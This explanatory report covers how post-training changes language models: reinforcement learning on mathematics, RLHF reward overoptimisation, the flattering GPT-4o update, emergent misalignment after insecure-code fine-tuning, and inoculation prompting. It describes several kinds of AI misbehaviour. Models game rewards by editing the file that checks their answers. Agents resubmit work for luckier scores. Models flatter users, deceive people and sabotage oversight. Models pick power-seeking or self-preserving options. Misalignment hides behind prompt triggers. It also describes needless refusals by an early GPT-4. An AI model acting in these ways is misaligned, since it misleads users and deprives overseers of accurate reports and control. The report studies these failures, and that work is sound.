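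Tan and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5 models on mathematics did little to improve their performance in other subjects. Scores on programming and science hardly changed, and some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Those models kept improving on mathematics tests that were not in the training data.

A lower score does not always mean that a model has lost an ability. One ToolUse task was to find five facts about axolotls, and the Qwen base model correctly made a single call to a fact-finding program. After the mathematics training, the model made the same call but then invented further interaction and repeated it, so the answer was marked wrong. On another test, the trained model's error was in its judgement. It accepted a false claim about which of two magazines had started first, though the text it was given included the dates.

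Fine-tuning on worked solutions lowered scores on more tests than reinforcement learning did. When Cheng and colleagues trained the Gemma and Qwen models on 40,000 solutions written by a larger Qwen model, Gemma got worse on all 14 tests outside mathematics and Qwen on ten. But the fine-tuning also raised Qwen's score on AIME 2024 from 14.3 to 63.0 per cent, compared with the 33.1 per cent it reached through reinforcement learning.

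### New abilities or old ones used more often

A model can improve because it has learned a new way to solve problems or because it more often uses one that it already had. If the second explanation is right, a developer could look for possible gains by sampling many answers from the model before training. Researchers therefore compare the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts, which they call pass@N. If the model solves a given problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

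1 − (1 − p)^N

An invented example with two problems shows how a model can do better on the first attempt and worse over many.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, chance per attempt | 50 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Problem 2, chance per attempt | 0.2 per cent | 0.01 per cent |
| Average success on one attempt | 25 per cent | 45 per cent |
| Average success within 1,024 attempts | 94 per cent | 55 per cent |

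According to Cheng and colleagues, Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given few attempts, but fewer when given many. This suggests that training concentrates a model on solutions it can already produce. Some models have even improved with random rewards, which can't teach them which answers are right. But Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported in the same year that longer training could widen the range of problems a model solves. According to Khatri and colleagues, Liu's team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and found solution strategies beyond those of the base model.

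Cheng and colleagues found both patterns by sampling 1,024 answers to each question. On AIME 2024, the mathematics training raised Qwen's success rate on one attempt from 15.7 to 33.5 per cent, but lowered its success rate within 1,024 attempts from 90.0 to 83.3 per cent. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, success on one attempt rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent, and success within 1,024 attempts rose from 34 to 51 per cent.

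The AIME result is weak evidence of lost ability. The test has only 30 questions, and the decline came from two of them. The base model had answered one correctly in three of 1,024 attempts and the other in just one, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Counting final answers can also credit a model for a lucky guess. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the base model got every question right at least once, which is unsurprising given 1,024 attempts and only a few options per question. Cheng and colleagues cite work in which checking the reasoning as well as the answer changed the comparison.

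Some gains are too large to attribute to chance. In one BoxNet puzzle, a model had to move three boxes to their targets, one of them through an intermediate square. Gemma failed in all 1,024 attempts before training and succeeded in 749 afterwards. The ability may not have been new, because the true success rate before training could have been as high as about 0.3 per cent. Training might have made a rare strategy common. A developer who relied on the attempts before training would still not have predicted the gain.

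Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies Qwen used on 240 questions, with 16 answers per question before training and 16 after. They used another language model to describe and group the strategies. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, which supports the idea that training concentrates the model on fewer approaches. But 12.7 per cent of the later answers used a strategy that was absent from the 16 earlier answers to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 earlier answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the later ones used a faster search. Sixteen samples are too few to tell whether the base model could also have found the faster method.

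To explain these results, the team proposed a theory in which a model first selects a strategy from a fixed list and then carries it out. Training makes strategies that work on the training problems more likely. This change carries over to a new problem to the extent that the model represents it similarly to a training problem. In a limiting case, the model uses only the strategies with the most support from training on the new problem, in the same proportions to one another as before training.

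For example, suppose the base model chooses algebra 50 per cent of the time on a new problem, exhaustive search 30 per cent and geometry 20 per cent. If training supports algebra and search equally and geometry less, the model stops choosing geometry, and the probabilities of algebra and search rise to 62.5 and 37.5 per cent. The model will then do better if the problem requires algebra and fail if it requires geometry. In this theory, fine-tuning on worked solutions is more likely than reinforcement learning to cause forgetting, because it supports only the strategies in the examples rather than every strategy that works.

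The same mechanism can make a model solve more or fewer problems in a given number of attempts. If training makes a rare but useful strategy more common, the model solves problems it previously seemed unable to solve. A higher pass@1024 therefore doesn't prove that the model learned a new strategy. But the theory can't settle whether real models learn new strategies, because it assumes a fixed set of them.

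It also assumes that the model's internal representation of each problem stays fixed and that those of different training problems do not overlap. To derive the two scaling laws, Cheng and colleagues further assumed that there is only one training problem and that the model has already learned to carry out its strategies. Under these conditions, both the S-shaped curve and the straight line closely approximate progress over a limited range of compute. This helps explain why both laws fitted the first 200 steps, but it does not show which one a longer run will follow.

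To forecast whether mathematics training will improve or damage another skill, a developer would have to list the relevant strategies and measure the overlap between problems before training. Cheng and colleagues show that their results fit the theory, but they applied it to particular cases after they had the results.

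## Does human feedback give developers the behaviour they intend?

Human feedback usually moves a model in the direction that developers want, but it can produce habits they didn't intend. Developers can predict that a model trained for long enough will exploit mistakes in its reward, and sometimes roughly when, but they can't yet predict which mistakes. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that had done well in most of its tests, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users.

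### From comparisons to a reward

No program can check whether an answer is tactful or clear, so RLHF relies on a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, and it is trained to give the preferred answer a higher number than the other.

Developers usually assume that the difference between two scores determines how often people will prefer one answer to the other. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give the standard formula, which dates from 1952. In its simplest form, it is

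P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73 per cent chance of being the person's choice. The reward model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B. Only differences matter. Adding 10 to every score would leave the loss unchanged.

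Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to earn high scores. With no restraint, the model could drift towards odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and train the model to maximise

average reward − β × divergence

The divergence is the average, over the answers the new model writes, of the logarithm of how many times as likely each answer is as it was under the starting model. If each of those answers is ten times as likely, the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3. The developer chooses β, which sets the strength of the penalty.

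For one prompt and a fixed list of possible answers, this problem has an exact solution:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan and the reward model wrongly gives flattery the highest score. The table shows the probability of each answer in per cent.

| Answer | Reward | Starting model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
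| Points out the flaw | 0 | 60 | 33 | 9 | 0.2 |
| Mixes praise and criticism | 0.5 | 30 | 27 | 12 | 0.7 |
| Flatters the user | 2 | 10 | 40 | 79 | 99 |

With a strong penalty, the mistake makes flattery more common. With a weak one, the model does almost nothing else.

### What developers specify

Developers choose the prompts, the raters, the raters' instructions, the weight of each reward and the strength of the penalty. OpenAI reports that vague instructions to its raters could lead to unwanted behaviour in GPT-4, including needless refusals. For example, an early version would not tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes.

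OpenAI specified the behaviour it wanted from GPT-4 in more detail by writing rubrics that classified an answer as, for example, a good refusal, an evasive refusal, a harmful answer or a safe answer. GPT-4 itself applied the rubrics, and training rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The finished GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content 82 per cent less often than GPT-3.5 did, and followed OpenAI's policy on sensitive subjects such as medical advice 29 per cent more often. The two models differ in other ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of RLHF, but they suggest that developers can get much of the behaviour they describe and measure.

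Whether developers get the behaviour they intend also depends on how well both models generalise. The reward model has to score answers that nobody compared, and the language model has to respond to prompts it was not trained on. Suppose that raters prefer the more thorough answer in a thousand comparisons, and that the thorough answers are also longer and more confident in tone. The comparisons fit a preference for any of these three qualities, and the developer has not specified which one to reward, so the reward model may learn some mixture of them.

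### What RLHF did to GPT-4

RLHF hardly changed GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exams, but OpenAI found that post-training made the model's confidence much less reliable on a set of MMLU questions. Before post-training, when GPT-4 gave an answer a probability of 70 per cent, the answer was right about 70 per cent of the time.

OpenAI doesn't explain the loss, but the exact solution above suggests how it could happen. Suppose the base model gives answer A a probability of 60 per cent and answer B 40 per cent, and these probabilities match how often such answers are correct. If the reward model scores A one point higher and β is 0.5, training raises A's probability to 92 per cent. The model still chooses A, so its exam score doesn't change, but it is now far too confident. A reward for the preferred answer need not penalise this overconfidence as pre-training does.

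The exam results are the best-known support for the idea that RLHF only draws out what a model already contains, but the TruthfulQA results in the same report complicate it. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods. The base version of GPT-4 did only slightly better on it than GPT-3.5, but improved greatly after RLHF. The base model may already have contained the right answers but repeated common sayings because it was imitating text. OpenAI did not check whether its RLHF data contained any of the test questions.

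In the exact solution, RLHF only multiplies existing probabilities, so an answer with zero probability would stay at zero. This is hardly a limit in practice, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability. With β at 0.1, a two-point advantage in reward multiplies an answer's odds by about 485 million. "Drawing out" behaviour can therefore include making the model do something it would practically never have done before, and developers can't use the idea to predict which behaviour that will be.

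The claim is too narrow to describe all of post-training for models from 2025 and 2026. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has produced large gains in mathematics and planning, though researchers still dispute how many of the underlying strategies were new. Developers also mix the methods. OpenAI's account of how it trained GPT-4o in 2025 lists rewards for correctness, helpfulness, safety and popularity with users in the same stage, which makes it hard to separate the effect of human preferences.

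*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some evidence that small open models may already be capable of better behaviour. In the study, AI agents devised methods to reduce faults such as flattery and deception in these models. About 74 per cent of the methods used answers written by the model being corrected, and the rules forbade copying from a stronger one.

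### When a higher reward means worse answers

A reward model predicts human judgments imperfectly, and training a language model against it for too long makes the answers worse. Measuring this with human raters would take a huge number of comparisons, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with its scores and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. Then they trained a language model against each small reward model and scored its answers with the large one.

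The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score, which counted as true quality, rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, true quality R followed

R = d(α − β ln d)

where d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model, and R is zero at the start. Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the penalty.

Quality peaks where the slope of the curve is zero:

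α − β ln d − β = 0, so ln d = α/β − 1

At the peak, R equals β × d. Quality falls back to its starting level when ln d reaches α/β. This happens e (about 2.7) times as far from the start as the peak. The table uses invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.4.

| d | Divergence (d²) | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 (peak) | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 149 | 0 |
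| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

Gao and colleagues found that as the reward model grew, α hardly changed and β fell smoothly. A developer could therefore estimate the peak for a larger reward model from smaller ones, but a small error in β would shift the estimate substantially. If β were really 0.44 in this example, the peak would come at a divergence of 13 instead of 20.

The team made one forecast before seeing the result, about best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The team proposed the equation R = d(α − βd) from results with n up to 1,000, then confirmed it with n up to 60,000. It chose the equation for reinforcement learning after looking at all the curves, so that fit is weaker evidence.

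The divergence penalty did not raise the peak in these experiments. It had the same effect as stopping training earlier, though the team warns this may depend on the settings. Collecting fresh comparisons during training should help more. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds and fits a new reward model for each, the law implies a gain of β × d × ln k. With the constants above, four rounds would raise quality at a distance of 4.5 from 1.79 to about 4.3. This assumes the constants stay the same from round to round, which the team did not test.

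A developer can't use the law to predict which fault will appear, because R is an average score and d is a distance without a direction. A model that pads its answers and one that flatters its users could have the same d and the same R. Gao and colleagues suggest that quality falls when training pushes answers beyond the range on which the reward model learned. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when it no longer helps. The researchers had seen models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. To foresee such a fault, a developer would need to know which accidental patterns the reward model had learned.

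Human judgement can also be wrong, but the experiment did not account for this because it treated the large reward model as the truth. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. They also warn that the law may stop holding once models are capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

### Later tests of the law

Direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model, can be over-optimised in the same way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao's equation also fits this family of methods when GPT-4 judges quality, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the length of answers, a known fault in the reward, did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse. Training can evidently still exploit other faults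 in the reward.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues propose one. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, the best achievable gain in quality is roughly proportional to

√min(ln M, K)

The derivation uses a simplified problem, in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve and the developer has to find a good answer from pairwise comparisons. The best of n draws improves very slowly as n grows, and the gain also grows very slowly with more data. When data are the limit, raising the gain by 41 per cent requires squaring the number of comparisons, M, for example from 10,000 to 100 million. The allowed divergence should grow only as fast as ln M, because beyond that the model is exploiting errors in the reward.

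Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of people. They trained reward models of 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of ln M explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in results. The rule could help a developer decide how much feedback to buy and how far to train.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI has described one such failure in unusual detail. It involved an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI had already released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. This one combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and more recent data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked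 beneficial when the company tested it separately.

One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. A thumbs-down is often a useful sign of a mistake, but users sometimes rate an answer highly because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how tests of separate changes can miss this. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and an agreeable one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.2 and 0.9. The honest answer scores higher overall as long as user ratings make up less than about 36 per cent of the reward. If their share starts at 10 per cent and two changes each add 15 percentage points, either change alone brings it to 25 per cent, and training still favours the honest answer. Both together bring it to 40 per cent, and training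 favours the agreeable one.

OpenAI ran its usual checks before the release. Its automated tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had just added to training. A model that had learned to win approval would score well in both training and the trial, so the trial was a poor check on the new reward.

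OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each model before release, gave the only warning. Some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems, but its release process didn't include a test for it. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers, and released the update because users in the trial had liked it.

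The release began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

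In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account on 2 May, it called the release "the wrong call" and promised to test for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics look good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. It also conceded that it could not predict every issue.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company called it an early assessment and did not report an experiment that removed the changes one at a time. It is therefore uncertain how much the user ratings contributed to the problem. The general danger was foreseeable, since OpenAI had discussed it, but the company lacked a measurement that would have shown that this version's behaviour was unacceptable.

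### Forecasting rare behaviour

When a developer knows what to look for, some forecasts of behaviour are fairly accurate. A test with a thousand prompts can easily miss a fault that occurs once in a million conversations. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate such risks from small tests. They measure the probability that each prompt will produce the behaviour, even if none of the sampled answers shows it. They then measure how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts.

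The method assumes that −ln p for the riskiest prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, and it fits this trend to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. In the invented example below, the factor is two-thirds.

| Number of prompts | −ln p for the riskiest prompt | p for the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
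| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |

Many safe-looking prompts can also add up to a serious risk. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one will produce it is 63 per cent.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, with prompts that asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1 per cent would count as a success if the true value were anywhere from 0.1 to 10 per cent. Still, a simple test of 900 prompts might have shown no failures. Over a wider range of test sizes, the method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for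 a method based on the whole distribution of prompts.

The team also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions, depending on its instructions. The forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. Where the test had shown no misbehaviour, the average error was 14 points.

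These forecasts cover how a finished model will behave in wider use, not how the next round of training will change it. The method also assumes that future prompts will resemble the test prompts, but people who want to misuse a model adapt their requests. And a developer has to name the behaviour in advance, so the method could not have revealed GPT-4o's flattery to a company that was not measuring it.

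Forecasting across training runs is harder because different behaviours follow different trends. William Held and colleagues reported in 2025 that risk-related behaviours in base models follow different trends even before human feedback. A developer who has measured the trend for one such behaviour can't assume that the others will follow it.

### Repair by trial and measurement

Developers may not need to predict a fault if they can measure and remove it. Chen and colleagues, two of them at Anthropic (one as a fellow), assigned this task to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 for ten faults, including sycophancy, deception, hallucination and compliance with disguised harmful requests, in open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

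For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor and received a score. It could see what the other agents had tried. The score was based on three to five tests of the fault, and for each test it measured the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

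(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The researchers multiplied these shares together, so a method scored zero if it failed to improve the model's result on even one test. They also rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's knowledge, mathematical skill or ability to follow instructions.

The agents reduced all ten faults. Their top methods improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods the researchers selected for further trials worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In a separate experiment, improving results on a single test did not fix the model's behaviour generally. This fits the GPT-4o case, in which a model could do well on one measure of approval and still behave badly.

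The reported scores are too high, because each is the best of roughly 150 attempts and some of the winner's lead is luck. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would score about 5 points above average. Some agents tried to exploit this by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a better score. Chen and colleagues identified 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods, 26 of which were these reruns. The test that the agents never saw and separate conversations with an automated auditor are better evidence that the repairs were real.

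The team also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for methods. The researchers had up to eight hours each but could not revise their ideas after seeing results, so they had to predict what would work. Their ideas covered seven of the ten faults. For three of the seven, no idea both scored above zero and passed the checks on ability. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the agents had the large advantage of being able to fail and try again, so the comparison is weak evidence of which group had the better understanding.

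In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on repairing an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Over about 60 hours it tried more than 50 sets of training data, and the best had only about 2,400 examples. The repaired model scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. Sonnet had used the same kind of audit to choose its data, and Anthropic's own training had to deal with many other behaviours.

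This approach depends on having a good measurement. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research on problems that people find hard to judge could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving developers confident in a model that is still unsafe. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have no measure to improve when a fault is new or too rare to have a test. They propose training a forecaster on successive generations of models to predict each generation's faults from what developers knew about the previous one.

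## How good are explanations found after the fact?

Some explanations of a surprising result help developers change the next model, while others only fit the model they already have. Developers can tell them apart in three ways. First, a good explanation rules out some possible results, because one that fits every result can never be wrong. Second, the effect should disappear if developers remove the supposed cause and change nothing else. Third, the explanation should correctly predict a new case, such as another model or different training data.

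Few explanations pass all three tests. Changing the metric made some emergent abilities look gradual, but others still appeared suddenly. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o's flattery did not include an experiment that removed the suspected causes one at a time. Explanations of four later or better-studied cases have more evidence.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

Starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward. After users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175 per cent since the model's launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52 per cent. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming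 at the time.

The words became more common again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy responses made up 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin". On average, they mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. If the model had simply picked up a fashion from the internet, the mentions would have been spread more evenly across responses. But the playful prompt could have produced this pattern without any effect from training.

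OpenAI then compared answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other answers to the same task. The reward for the Nerdy style was higher for the answers with creatures in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. This is good evidence that training encouraged the habit, at least under the Nerdy prompt.

The evidence for how the habit spread is weaker. OpenAI applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion during training, so OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred. It also suggested a feedback loop, in which some rewarded answers mention goblins, developers reuse the model's answers as fine-tuning examples, and the model becomes more likely to mention them. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 did contain many examples with these words.

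This account is plausible, but another reward or a change in the data could also have made goblins more common with and without the prompt. To rule this out, OpenAI would need to repeat the training without the Nerdy reward and keep everything else the same, but it did not report doing so.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of the creatures fell. This shows that the prompt affected the model's output, but it is little evidence about the reward, which had already shaped the model. OpenAI also removed the reward from training and filtered out data with creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4 had, although it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the mentions in Codex, its coding tool. A model trained from the start without the reward and on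 filtered data would test the explanation better, though a drop in goblin mentions would not show which of the two changes had caused it.

### Harmful answers after training on insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models to answer coding requests with code that contained security flaws. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, but it is not directly connected to the emergent abilities of larger models. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when the models learned from secure code, or from insecure code presented as educational.

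*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the result with 6,000 coding examples. Training GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance also produced the effect, but training on correct advice did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

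The team calls the result surprising because the training task, writing insecure code, gives little hint of how broadly the model will misbehave. The size of the effect also varies widely. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to 26.8 per cent of unrelated prompts after training on medical data, 34.5 per cent after finance and 27.3 per cent after sports. An earlier study of insecure code found a rate of 4.01 per cent, according to *Position* (2026), which criticises the evidence in this field. The studies used different models and tests, so a developer could not use one study's rate to forecast another's.

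Wang and colleagues explain the effect with personas. During pre-training, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including villains and people who give sarcastic advice. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens these characters because they make the bad answers more probable, which lowers the loss. These characters also behave badly in other ways, so the model's behaviour gets worse on subjects that were not in the fine-tuning data.

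To test this, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down the model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features, the team selected 1,000 that had become more active after fine-tuning, then added or subtracted each one while the model was writing. The most effective feature, which they named the "toxic persona", is normally active on text by morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them.

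The feature also gave some warning of misalignment. When the team mixed good and bad training examples, misaligned answers appeared once about 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad. The toxic persona was already more active with 5 per cent bad examples, when the usual test still showed no misalignment. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored zero on the main test of misalignment but had become more deceptive on other tests.

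These results are much stronger evidence than a plausible story, because the team manipulated the supposed cause. But the team already knew what misbehaviour to look for and had prompts that reliably produced it. The team acknowledges that an unknown fault would be harder to find after long and varied training.

Later studies suggest that a single persona is too simple an explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing one direction from a model's internal activity cut misaligned answers from 17 to 0.25 per cent. Removing the same direction only from the changes made by fine-tuning reduced the rate only to 13 per cent. Most of what the model had learned therefore lay outside that direction but affected its answers through it. The paper also cites evidence that persona directions form early in pre-training and can still steer the finished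 model, which supports the idea that fine-tuning draws on characters the model already has.

A direction found in one model can fail in another. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), researchers took a direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice. Misalignment increased, even though both models came from the same original model. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced misalignment. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that fine-tuning also weakens some features, and that reactivating them can restore good behaviour. A developer would therefore have to watch for the loss of good traits as well as the growth of bad ones.

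It is also unclear what the persona explanation rules out. *Position* describes models fine-tuned on harmless but unusual preferences, with no malicious examples. It classed 5.88 per cent of the coherent answers as misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences, and 4.52 per cent after training on scatological ones. A supporter of the persona explanation could reply that training on odd tastes brings out an odd character. This reply would fit almost any result unless the supporter can say in advance which tastes will have that effect.

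### Giving permission to cheat

The experiment with educational code suggests that what a model learns from an act depends on the context. Training on insecure code led to misalignment when the model hid the flaws from a user who wanted working code, which is a betrayal. The same code did not lead to misalignment when the user had asked for an example of a security flaw, which made providing one helpful.

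This idea matters for reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the intended task, for example by changing the tests that check its code. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that reward hacking in production reinforcement learning could lead to emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found no broad misalignment in their model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks, but it did become more willing to deceive people and sabotage oversight.

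If the harm comes from learning to cheat against the developer's wishes, the developer may be able to prevent it by changing the prompt to allow cheating. Researchers call this inoculation prompting. The developer requests the unwanted behaviour during training and removes the request afterward.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, changed training prompts to ask for the behaviour they didn't want the model to learn. In one of their four settings, they fine-tuned a model on code that passed the given tests but failed on other inputs, using prompts that asked for exactly that kind of code. In all four settings, the models learned less of the unwanted behaviour, with little loss of the desired abilities. Prompts that brought out more of the unwanted behaviour before training also reduced it more when used in training. A developer can therefore compare candidate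 prompts on the model before training and pick one likely to work, a kind of forecast that few post-hoc explanations make possible.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning task in which the model has to write an arithmetic expression but can cheat by editing the file that checks its answer. When the training prompt included a sentence that pointed to the loophole, two Qwen models cheated nearly 100 per cent of the time. When the researchers removed the sentence after training, the models almost stopped cheating.

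The models had still learned to cheat, and did so whenever the sentence was present. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains inoculation as a change in what the model associates with the prompt, which fits this result. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind triggers in the context. If a user's prompt resembles the training prompt, the bad behaviour might return.

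A simpler possible explanation of the *Countdown-Code* result is that the models learned to cheat only when they saw that particular sentence, whatever it meant. Researchers could test this by training with an equally distinctive sentence unrelated to cheating. If that sentence worked just as well, permission would not be the cause. Wichers's finding that more suggestive prompts give more protection is some evidence that the meaning matters.

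### Better mathematics from random rewards

Reinforcement learning is supposed to work because it rewards good answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced that reward with less informative or wrong ones to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which initially scored 49.4 per cent on the MATH-500 problems.

| What the reward favoured | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
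| The model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Nothing, because a virtual coin toss decided | 21.4 |
| Answers in the required format | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models gained little from the random and wrong rewards, or got worse. The result from random rewards is the hardest to explain, because GRPO scores each answer relative to its group's average, so random rewards are as likely to discourage a correct answer as to encourage it.

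Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen often wrote Python code when solving problems, although it could not run the code. Before training, 65 per cent of its answers contained code, and 60.9 per cent of those were correct, compared with 28.0 per cent of those without code. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6 per cent. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift would have added about 10 points to the score, roughly half the gain.

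The team tested this explanation by making the model begin its answers with a sentence about using Python. Qwen's score rose by 15.0 points without any training, while a Llama model's fell by 21.6. In another experiment, the team rewarded only answers without code. The gain from rewarding the right format then disappeared, but the gain on MATH-500 from rewarding wrong answers remained. Code therefore partly explains the gains from some of the rewards.

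Shao and colleagues suggested that random rewards could encourage a model to write code because of clipping, GRPO's limit on the size of each update. With a limit of 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.50 is stopped at 0.60, but a token at 0.85 would be stopped only at 1.02, which no probability can reach. The limit therefore never holds back the model's most likely behaviour, and random updates could end up reinforcing it. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* gives this explanation.

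When Shao's team removed clipping, training no longer produced the steady improvement, though some runs improved by chance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, ran a similar experiment with the same model, but their runs often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens, and they calculated that its effect was at least 17 times smaller than that of the ordinary updates.

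Chen and colleagues argue that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. If n of the G answers to a problem are correct, random rewards lose an average of

n × (G − n) / G

from the encouragement that correct answers should have received. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But this is exactly the amount of encouragement that a correct reward would have given in the first place. Random rewards still favour neither right nor wrong answers on average. The formula helps to explain why training is steadier in strong models, but not why they improve.

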